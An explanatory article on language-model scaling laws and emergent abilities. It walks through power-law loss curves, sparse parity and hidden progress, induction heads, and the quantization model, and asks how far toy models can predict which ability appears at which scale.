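# Which capabilities appear at which scale, and what toy models of emergence can predict

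## What a scaling law predicts and what an emergent ability is

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next in a passage. When developers use more resources to train such a network, its predictions improve on average along a curve smooth enough to extrapolate. Individual skills do not always improve this smoothly. For example, a series of ever larger models may fail almost completely at adding three-digit numbers, and then the next model may get most of the sums right. Researchers call such skills emergent abilities, and they have proposed several simple theories of why the jumps happen. Whether a developer could have used any of these theories to predict, before training, which ability would appear in which model is a separate, harder question.

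### Loss, parameters, tokens and FLOPs

The word fragments are called tokens. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters step by step so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that came next. Parameters are the numbers inside the network that determine how it turns input into output. GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind much of the early work on this subject, has 175 billion of them.

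Pretraining loss measures how badly the network predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that occurred, and the pretraining loss is the average over all tokens. A network that gave every correct token a probability of one tenth would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, 10 in this example, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

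Training also costs arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOPs, single additions or multiplications. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reckoned about two operations per parameter to run one token through the network, and twice that to work out the adjustments. That gives a rule of thumb for the total training compute *C* of a network with *N* parameters that sees *D* tokens:

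$$C \approx 6ND$$

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. "Scale" can mean the number of parameters, training tokens or FLOPs, and it matters which one a writer means.

### The power law

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the network design that nearly all language models share, at sizes from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Where text was plentiful and size was the only limit, the loss followed

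$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

This is a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes of the plot are logarithmic (Weng, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, 2026). The formula gives a loss of 2.50 at 500 million parameters and 2.38 at a billion, and each doubling of the parameter count multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Between those two sizes, the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from about 8.2% to 9.3%.

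The exponent for compute is smaller still, about 0.05, even when the developer divides the budget between size and text in the best way. Ten times the compute therefore takes about 11% off the loss, and halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a millionfold increase. The formula cannot hold for ever, because some of what people write is unpredictable to any reader. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave the loss a floor:

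$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss that an ideal predictor would still incur. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the network is trained on more text. *A*, *B* and the two exponents are fitted to training runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, uses the same form with compute as the single variable, and adds that the straight line has been observed over large but finite ranges.

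Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the advice developers drew from the law. The 2020 paper had implied that with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times the text. After more than 400 training runs, Hoffmann's team concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. The earlier group had used one fixed training schedule for all its models, which overstated the loss of shorter runs. To test the new advice, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) on the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. A scaling law is therefore specific to a training recipe, and anyone forecasting from one assumes that the developer will either keep to that recipe or know how the new one differs.

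A scaling law also doesn't predict when models will reach a given loss, because that depends on future spending and technique as well. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, plots the loss of 13 OpenAI models against release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI measured these losses on a held-out sample of its own code, so they can't be compared with the figures above.

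### Abilities that jump

A model's average loss is easier to predict than its performance on a particular task. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than conditions on a particular day. Its main example is three-digit addition in the GPT-3 series. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

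A model can go from useless to good at arithmetic while its loss still follows the scaling law, because any one task is a tiny part of what a model can output. Suppose that answers to such sums make up one token in a million of the test text, and that a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 80%. The loss on those tokens falls by ln 80, about 4.4 nats, but the average loss falls by only 4.4 millionths of a nat, too little to notice on the curve.

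Wei, Tay and colleagues popularised the term "emergent abilities" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), taking the idea of emergence from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. They define an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Read literally, that would cover an ability that improves gradually from nothing. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although Wei and colleagues clearly meant both. The fuller definition adds that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the ability. On a plot, scores stay at zero or at the level of random guessing (the chance floor) over a range of scale, then rise.

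Wei and colleagues collected examples from models of 2020 to 2022, among them these:

| Ability | Model in which it appeared | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU, exam questions on 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

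These models are long obsolete, so the table only records where some abilities jumped under the training recipes of those years. Many abilities never jumped. Wei and a co-author, Rishi Bommasani, wrote in Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) that on many tasks performance either grows predictably with scale or surges from random-level at some threshold.

The values in the last two columns can differ between model families. Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability first appears is "not an immutable property of the ability". On an arithmetic test that mixed three-digit sums with two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 began to score above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³, roughly five times as much. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters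 and GPT-3 with 175 billion did little better than guess, while PaLM scored above chance with only 62 billion parameters and less training compute. Wei and colleagues suspected better training data and differences in design, such as the way PaLM splits numbers into digits, but nobody had run the very expensive experiments that would separate the causes.

The jumps may also have been less sharp than they looked. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that with five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a smooth but steep curve can look like a break. All-or-nothing scoring may produce some of the jumps too, though this is disputed. Others object to using benchmark curves at all, sharp or smooth, and argue that an ability should count as emergent only if a compact mechanism inside the network explains it. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci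 (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, lean towards this view and report that most of the 137 abilities in the 2022 catalogue have not been tested against that criterion.

### Four things a theory might predict

Wei and colleagues concluded that they could not predict the scale at which an ability would emerge. "Predicting emergence" can mean several things, though, and some are much easier than others. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) separates predicting which abilities a model of a certain size will develop from predicting the full set of abilities that such models could ever develop. For judging theories it helps to cut more finely. Before training, a theory might predict:

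1. that some jump will occur, without saying which ability will make it;
2. the order in which abilities will appear;
3. the scale at which a named ability will appear;
4. the existence of an ability that nobody has listed.

The order in which abilities appear can be easy to predict even when the scale is hard. Anyone would guess that a model learns three-digit addition before five-digit addition, but that guess gives no estimate of how much larger the model must be. GPT-3 managed three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters and four- and five-digit addition at 175 billion, more than ten times the size. To predict the scale at which a named ability appears, a theory must specify a test for that ability and the training recipe, since PaLM's 14 tasks show that the recipe alone can reverse the ranking of models.

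An ability that nobody has listed is even harder to predict, and it can go unnoticed even after training. As CSET puts it, "we can't predict capabilities that we didn't think to measure". Ganguli and colleagues argued that whole areas of a model's competence may stay unknown until somebody supplies the right input. One example is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei and colleagues found that it beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOPs or more. An evaluator who had never heard of the technique would have recorded those models' failures on multi-step problems without learning that they could do better.

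A recent OpenAI forecast shows why it is worth keeping the four separate. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed pretraining loss as a common yardstick for the industry and published OpenAI's own record. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's test set, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. This forecast gives a rough loss at which something will appear but doesn't name any ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (reprinted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Neither the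 scaling laws nor the 2022 catalogue contains a counterexample.

Pretraining loss is also an incomplete guide to a model's abilities after the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning. A theory that maps pretraining scale to abilities can therefore, at best, predict the abilities a model has before reinforcement learning.

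### What a toy model is for

Large models are too complicated, and too expensive to train repeatedly, for anyone to work out from first principles why an ability appeared when it did. Theorists therefore build toy models, which are tasks or mathematical models simple enough to analyse fully, each meant to reproduce one feature of the large ones. For example, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trains two-layer transformers to predict the next step of a random walk over a random network of 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links. Their loss follows a power law in both model size and data, which fits considerably better than an exponential.

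The toy model shows that a power law in the data is not necessary for a power law in the loss, since neither the network nor the walks contain one. Language models may still inherit their scaling laws from language, where a few words are very common and most are rare. But accounts such as the quantization model, which derives the smooth curve from discrete skills whose frequencies follow a power law, describe only one possible way the curve can arise.

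Random walks, however, have no counterpart of three-digit addition. Before a toy model can predict anything about a named ability, someone has to specify which quantity in the toy corresponds to which feature of the real model, and how to measure it in advance. If the only way to find the quantity is to train the large model and see when the ability appears, the theory can explain the jump but can't predict it. Explaining a jump afterwards is much easier, because a theory with one adjustable number can be fitted to wherever the jump occurred.

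On Word in Context, the last row of the table, GPT-3 did no better than chance in the one-shot test, even at full size. Its developers suggested that the network's architecture or training objective might be the cause, and recommended trying a network of comparable size that processes text in both directions. This explanation fit every result available at the time, but Google's PaLM, which also processes text in only one direction, later scored well above chance at 540 billion parameters.

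## Hidden progress before a sudden jump in sparse parity

Sparse parity is a toy model of an ability that improves suddenly. Suppose a ten-bit string is 1011001010 and the secret positions are the second, fourth and seventh. The bits there are 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 2, so the string's label is "even". Changing the fourth bit would make the label "odd", while changing the fifth would do nothing. The learner gets random strings with their labels and has to find the secret positions. Researchers write *n* for the length of the string and *k* for the number of secret positions, so here *n* = 10 and *k* = 3.

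With 50 bits and three relevant ones there are 19,600 possible lists, and with four there are 230,300. That is not many for a computer, and about 25 labelled strings would nearly always be enough to leave only the right list, since each string rules out about half of the wrong ones. Parity is hard because a nearly right list scores no better than a completely wrong one. Suppose the learner guesses positions 2, 4 and 9 instead of 2, 4 and 7. Its answer is wrong whenever bits 7 and 9 differ, which in random strings is half the time, so it scores 50%, the same as for a completely wrong list, even though two of its three positions are correct.

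Neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program uses a batch of examples to estimate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Methods that rely on noisy averages like these provably need a number of steps that grows roughly as *n* to a power proportional to *k*. Exact algebra finds the list much faster, but it fails when some of the labels are wrong.

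### A flat loss, then a drop

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained about 100 million small networks on sparse parity problems. The networks ranged from single artificial neurons to two-layer networks with 1,000 neurons and small transformers. In the main experiments, every training step used fresh random strings. On strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two to four relevant positions, every main type of network reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs, given a suitable learning rate (the size of the adjustments). Some networks learned even when 49% of the labels were flipped at random, so they can't have been solving the problem by exact algebra.

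Nearly all the loss curves stayed at chance level for a long time and then fell rapidly. For one simplified network, Barak and colleagues proved that with three or more relevant bits, the error stays at 49% or above for almost all of training, and that the remaining fraction of training approaches zero as the strings get longer.

On short strings, the number of steps to success stayed within

$$t \le c \cdot n^{\alpha k}$$

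where *c* and *α* are small constants that depend on the type of network. If training time follows this formula, one more relevant bit multiplies it by *n* to the power *α*. Because each step used new strings, a longer run was also a run on more data. A series of models trained on ever more data would therefore show the same flat stretch and drop as the checkpoints of a single run. On longer strings the exponent got worse, so anyone extrapolating from short strings would have predicted success too early.

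### What builds up during the flat stretch

The time runs take to learn is evidence that training does not find the right list by random search. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any other particular try, yet Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million runs. The time to learn also depended mostly on the network's starting weights and much less on which strings came up during training.

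The simplest case of what happens instead is a single neuron whose weights all start at 1. Write the bits as +1 and −1, so that the label is the product of the relevant bits, χ(*x*). The neuron adds up the bits and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Apart from its sign, the gradient for weight *i* is the average over all strings of

$$\chi(x)\, x_i \,\mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_j x_j \ge 0\Big]$$

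The last factor is 1 when the string has at least as many +1s as −1s, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the label by the bit at position *i* leaves a product of *k* − 1 bits if the position is relevant, because the bit cancels, and a product of *k* + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. Both products correlate slightly with whether +1s are in the majority, but the shorter one correlates more strongly. Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap.

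For a string of 51 bits with four relevant ones, the formula gives an average of about 0.0011 for each relevant weight and 0.00007 for each irrelevant one, ignoring signs. Each string contributes −1, 0 or +1, so the average needs several hundred thousand strings to be as large as its own noise, and a few million to identify all four positions reliably. Training accumulates this signal over many small steps, and progress shows up in the loss only once the relevant weights have grown larger than all the others.

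Barak's team define a progress measure as any quantity computed from the state of training that helps to predict the time remaining. This is a loose definition. If a program tries every list in a fixed order, the number of lists tried so far would qualify. The measure they plotted is the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value:

$$\rho_t = \max_i \left| w_{t,i} - w_{0,i} \right|$$

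A relevant weight drifts in one direction, so its distance from its starting value grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while an irrelevant weight wanders and its distance grows only with the square root of that number. The measure therefore rises faster on real parity labels than on random ones, even while the loss is flat. It can be computed without the secret list, but the theory was needed to suggest plotting it. Barak and colleagues also did not work out how to use it to predict when the jump will happen.

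The one exception to the flat stretch was a setup with large batches and 1,000 neurons that each raise their input to the *k*-th power, where the error fell steadily from the start. So whether parity produces a jump depends on the network and the training settings as well as the task.

### Width, data and luck

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, gave each network a fixed set of *m* strings to reuse, instead of an endless supply. They proved that a network with *r* parameters, trained for *T* steps, cannot learn every parity with probability above *δ* unless, roughly,

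$$r \, T \, m \;\ge\; \frac{\delta}{2}\binom{n}{k}$$

A developer with too little data can make up for it with a larger network or a longer run, or can accept that most runs will fail. The inequality gives only a minimum, so meeting it does not guarantee success.

They then trained about 200,000 networks, 50 at each combination of settings, with 10 to 100,000 neurons and 100 to a million strings. At some dataset sizes, widening the network alone raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. Their explanation is that each neuron starts with random weights, a few happen to start with weights that make the relevant bits easier to find, and a wide network has more of these neurons. In a smaller test, they trained a network of 100 neurons, kept the five with the largest final weights, reset those five to their starting values and trained them alone. The five learned quickly, while most random sets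 of five did not.

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) works out the two extremes of this trade-off. For 50-bit strings with four relevant bits, its construction uses 78,400 neurons and finds the relevant bits from a single coarse measurement of the gradient. A single neuron can also find them from one measurement, but that measurement must be more precise as the strings get longer.

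The boundary between failure and success, which would help in forecasting a jump, is harder to locate. In some experiments, networks of a given width succeeded at one dataset size, failed at larger ones and succeeded again at still larger ones. Where this happened was sensitive to weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. Edelman and colleagues write that their results are too coarse to predict how the smallest sufficient dataset grows with *n*, *k* and width.

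The order of the examples also matters, so two tasks with the same rule can take very different amounts of training. In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026), a network learned a parity of 5 bits out of 50 from a moderate number of strings when each string was a random step away from the one before, even though there are 2.1 million possible sets of 5 bits.

### Runs that learn the skill and runs that don't

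A seed is the number from which a training program generates its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they can't tell whether a change comes from the size or the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

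At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, so a researcher with one run per size could easily have seen a sudden jump. There was also a real threshold at three layers, where successful runs first appeared, but this was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. The two groups remained when Zhao's team scored the models by loss instead of exact answers.

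Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family, randomised the final attention layer and output layer, and continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, the exam benchmark. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, some of the 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format, and the rest scored 25%, the level of guessing, or better. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or better.

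This is weaker evidence than 80 separate pretraining runs would be, because the copies shared most of their starting weights and differed mostly in answer format, not knowledge. Still, the training losses of the 80 seeds formed a single smooth cluster that showed no sign of the split. Near such a threshold, a forecast based only on scale or loss can at best give the probability that a given run will have the skill.

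### Jumps inside language models

An induction head is a part of a transformer that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how these heads form within a short window of training. No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with this window, and small models trained on a different dataset also formed the heads this way. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models that had formed the heads were worse at predicting tokens that broke a pattern set earlier in the text.

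Once researchers knew the mechanism, they could measure it directly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) uses "induction strength", a head's attention to the correct earlier label minus its attention to the incorrect one. In that experiment, the measure helps to explain the drop in loss but gives little warning of it, because the heads emerged at the same time.

Researchers have had more success using training settings to predict when induction heads form. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) relates their formation to the batch size, the context size (how much text the model reads at once) and how often pairs of tokens repeat. With larger batches and contexts, the jump comes after fewer training steps but more tokens. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025)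 that the time to formation in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length.

A formula based on a run's settings predicts the same jump time for every run that shares them. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses signals from inside a run to forecast when that particular seed will jump. It also reports that in Pythia, a public family of models of different sizes, all five models jumped at the same token count. For this ability, the amount of training text seems to have mattered more than the size of the network.

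Induction heads are unusual in that their formation is visible in the overall loss. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that smaller jumps happen throughout training, but that the sum of many jumps at different times is a smooth curve. Their method, POLCA, splits the loss up by token and by direction, where a direction is a fixed combination of changes to all the weights. They choose directions along which the loss curves most sharply, and discard those along which the average loss rises over the whole run. For each token *x* and direction *b*, they then estimate how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement in that direction:

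$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \, \langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

The gradient term measures how sensitive the loss on *x* is to movement along *b*, and the other term is the distance the weights moved along *b*. POLCA adds a correction for curvature and then groups tokens whose curves along a direction have similar shapes.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tried this on a transformer with 9 million parameters learning to add three-digit numbers, the task on which GPT-3's performance had jumped. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions but did not isolate carrying, since only 51% of the tokens in the purest group involved a carry. With POLCA the purest group reached 97%, though this was the best of many groups and finding it required labels that marked the carries. About 36% of the POLCA groups had a jump after step 1,000, when the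 overall loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

They also trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, and 22 of the 26 directions they kept had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group was predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and so far they have applied it only to small models. It also picks its directions using the finished run, so it can only date jumps that have already happened.

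### How well this predicts

Someone who knows *n*, *k* and the training recipe can estimate how long a network will take to learn parity on long strings by timing it on shorter ones and fitting the growth rate, allowing for the worsening exponent. They can also expect the network to learn a three-bit parity before a four-bit one on strings of the same length.

A model in Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*, allows a more exact calculation. The strength of a skill is the product of two weights, *a* and *b*. Each weight's size sets how fast the other grows, so the product creeps up at first and then rises quickly towards its target *S*:

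$$\frac{ab}{S} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{S}{a_0 b_0}-1\right)e^{-2Sft}}$$

Here *a*₀ and *b*₀ are the starting weights, which are equal and small, and *f* is larger for skills that appear more often in the data. If the product starts at a millionth of its target, it takes 11.6 time units of 1/(2*Sf*) to reach 10% of the target and only another 4.4 to reach 90%. The curves closely match the jumps of a small network trained on many parity tasks of different frequencies, a setup that also underlies the quantization model. But Nam and colleagues built the parity functions into the model and calibrated it on the first skill the network learned, so it can predict when later skills will appear only for someone who already has the list of skills and has seen one of them appear.

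Nobody has the equivalent inputs for the abilities of language models. It is unclear which bits are relevant to three-digit addition for a transformer that learns from web text, or how many irrelevant ones it has to ignore. Barak and colleagues leave open how far, if at all, real language tasks contain parity-like searches. So parity gives a good reason to expect some jumps after long flat stretches, and a rough order within a family of similar tasks, but it can't predict the scale at which a particular ability will appear.

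Progress measures could still give warning during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, points out that a capability can appear suddenly while its mechanism develops gradually, so testing the behaviour of intermediate checkpoints offers limited assurance about the final model. Measuring the mechanism should work better, but researchers must first know what to measure. They derived the weight-movement measure by analysing how networks solve parity, and induction strength came after they had worked out what induction heads do. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* also tried an indicator that needs no labels for the skill, but it failed a confirmation test. A progress measure might therefore warn that a known ability is about to appear in a new run, but for an ability that no model has yet shown, researchers have no known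 mechanism from which to derive a measure.

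## The quantization model of scaling

Parity shows how a network can learn one skill suddenly after a long flat stretch. A language model learns an enormous number of skills, yet its average loss falls smoothly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed that the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. From a few assumptions about how often each skill is useful, they derived formulas for how fast the loss should fall as parameters or data increase and for the scale at which each skill should appear.

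### The assumptions

Michaud and colleagues suppose that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible packets, which they call quanta. Each quantum is a basic skill, such as a fact the network can retrieve or an algorithm it can run. A network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which ones it has. They took the word "quantization" from Max Planck, who assumed in 1900 that energy comes in indivisible packets. It does not refer here to storing a network's weights at lower precision.

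The use frequency of a quantum is the fraction of training tokens on which it improves prediction. Michaud et al. assume that networks learn quanta in order of use frequency, from highest to lowest. A larger model would therefore have learned all the quanta a smaller one has, plus the next ones in that order.

They also assume that the frequencies follow a power law. The *k*-th quantum on the list helps on a fraction

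$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

of tokens. Here *α* is a positive constant, and ζ(*α* + 1), the sum of *k* to the power −(*α* + 1) over all *k*, makes the fractions add up to 1. A power law is plausible, since word frequencies roughly follow one and Ari Brill's percolation model of data offers a way to derive it, but in the quantization model it is simply an assumption.

### Deriving the exponents

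Suppose that each token depends on a single quantum. The loss on that token is *b* while the network lacks the quantum and *a* once the network has it. A network that has learned the first *n* quanta then has an average loss of

$$L(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} b\,p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k$$

The last sum is the fraction of tokens whose quantum the network has not yet learned. An integral approximates it well when *n* is large:

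$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \approx \frac{1}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\int_n^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

This gives the scaling law

$$L(n) \approx L_\infty + C\,n^{-\alpha}, \qquad L_\infty = a, \quad C = \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

If *α* = 0.34, a network that has learned the 1,000 most useful quanta still lacks the quantum it needs on about 8% of tokens. The next quantum matters for only about one token in 37,000, so learning it barely lowers the average loss, even though the loss on those tokens drops from *b* to *a*. Halving the 8% takes about 7,700 quanta in total. Michaud and colleagues also let the loss before learning be higher for rarer quanta, and got either an exact power law or one with a small logarithmic correction.

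The next step is to connect *n* to things a developer can buy. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network with *N* parameters has room for a number of quanta proportional to *N*, and the loss falls towards its floor as

$$L(N) - L_\infty \propto N^{-\alpha}$$

For data, suppose that a network must see *τ* useful examples of a quantum before it learns it. A training set of *D* tokens contains about *D p*ₖ examples for the *k*-th quantum, so the network gets down the list as far as the quantum for which *D p*ₙ = *τ*. Since *p*ₙ falls as *n* to the power −(*α* + 1), the number of quanta learned grows as *D* to the power 1/(*α* + 1), and

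$$L(D) - L_\infty \propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

The exponent for training steps in a single pass over the text is the same if a quantum that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn.

In this model, the data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent, because each further quantum takes the same number of parameters but needs more text than the one before. Parameters and data limit the network separately, and whichever is scarcer determines how many quanta it learns. To waste neither, a developer should grow the text faster than the network. With *α* = 0.34 and ten times the compute, the network should be 2.7 times as large and trained on 3.7 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended growing both by about 3.2 times.

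### A skill ten times rarer

The value 0.34 is the exponent that Hoffmann's team fitted to the parameter term of their law. Suppose that models trained by some recipe pick up a certain skill at 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. Another skill has a tenth of the use frequency. The training text must contain the same number of useful examples of it, so it needs ten times as many tokens, 200 billion. It also sits further down the list by a factor of

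$$10^{1/(\alpha+1)} = 10^{1/1.34} \approx 5.6$$

so the network needs room for 5.6 times as many quanta, or 5.6 billion parameters. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens and rises about 56-fold.

An error in a skill's estimated frequency makes the data forecast wrong by the same factor. Someone who thinks the second skill is as common as the first will underestimate the data it needs by a factor of 10 and the compute by a factor of about 56. For comparison, PaLM used about eight times the training compute of GPT-3. The data forecast doesn't depend on *α*, so a better measurement of the scaling law would not improve it.

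### Multitask sparse parity

To check that networks can behave this way, Michaud's team built a dataset of 500 parity problems. Each input starts with 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, followed by 100 random task bits. The bit that is on selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own three secret positions among the task bits, and the label is the parity of the bits at those positions. Subtask *i* appears with probability proportional to *i* to the power −1.4, so *α* = 0.4 and the most common subtask appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

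They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and separately varied the dataset from 10,000 to 5 million strings. Larger networks and networks trained on more data learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped at a particular scale, while the average loss over all 500 subtasks followed a power law.

The exponents fitted less well. The theory predicts an exponent of 0.29 for training steps, but the experiment gave 0.45. One reason is that the time to learn a subtask scaled as its frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1, so a subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn instead of ten. That alone would raise the predicted exponent to about 0.35. The derivation also assumes infinitely many quanta, but the experiment had 500, which should steepen the curve as the network nears the last of them.

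The data exponent was also too high when *α* was small. Michaud and colleagues suspect this happened because they stopped each run when the test loss was lowest, and some networks kept learning subtasks after that point. When they counted those subtasks too, the number learned grew with the data about as predicted. The parameter exponent was below *α* when *α* was small and above it when *α* was large, perhaps because extra width makes a network easier to train as well as giving it more capacity.

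Smooth scaling laws can arise from discrete jumps, and the jumps happen in roughly the order the theory predicts. But the researchers built the dataset to satisfy two of the theory's assumptions, discrete skills and power-law frequencies, so it can't show that language satisfies them. The result is also a reason for caution about forecasts, because the time to learn a subtask did not follow the predicted rule even though the exact frequencies were known.

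### An exact solution

The 2023 derivation assumes how long each quantum takes to learn. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) derived this time from the training process of a simplified model of multitask parity. The growth formula that Nam, Lee and colleagues used a year later comes from the same model. Each skill is learned along an S-shaped curve, at a speed proportional to the skill's frequency. Summing the curves gives exponents of *α* for parameters and *α*/(*α* + 1) for both time and data, as in the quantization model.

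The solution also predicts how loss scales with compute. If a developer has a compute budget *C* = *N* × *T*, where *N* is the number of skills the model has enough parameters to learn and *T* is the number of training steps, it is best to train just long enough to learn the *N*-th skill. The loss above the floor then falls as *C* to the power −*α*/(*α* + 2). With *α* = 0.34, ten times the compute removes about 28% of that loss.

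A real network learns more slowly than this model because it has to learn which bits matter. Nam and colleagues corrected for this with one constant, which they measured by training a two-layer network on a single skill. The network learned about 22 times more slowly than the model. After they slowed the model by that factor, it predicted the learning curves of a network with 1,000 neurons trained on five skills at once. The fifth skill was 13 times rarer than the first, so the model predicted that its jump would come 13 times later.

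This uses a skill's frequency and one calibration run to forecast when the skill will appear, and in this case learning time was inversely proportional to frequency. Michaud's experiment may have departed from that rule because of the optimiser. Nam's networks used plain gradient descent, while Michaud's used Adam, a variant that rescales the steps for each weight and could speed up the learning of rare subtasks. Most language models train with variants of Adam.

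The model again needed a correction, this time for the amount of data. With the parity functions built in, it can learn a skill from a single example, while a network needs many. The extended model therefore requires a fixed number of examples per skill, which plays the same role as *τ* in the quantization model.

### Single tokens in language models

Text has no control bits to mark which skill is needed to predict each token. To look for jumps anyway, Michaud's team recorded the loss of seven Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens of held-out text. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, excluding the embedding and unembedding layers. The average loss of the six smallest followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had found. The largest did not fit the trend.

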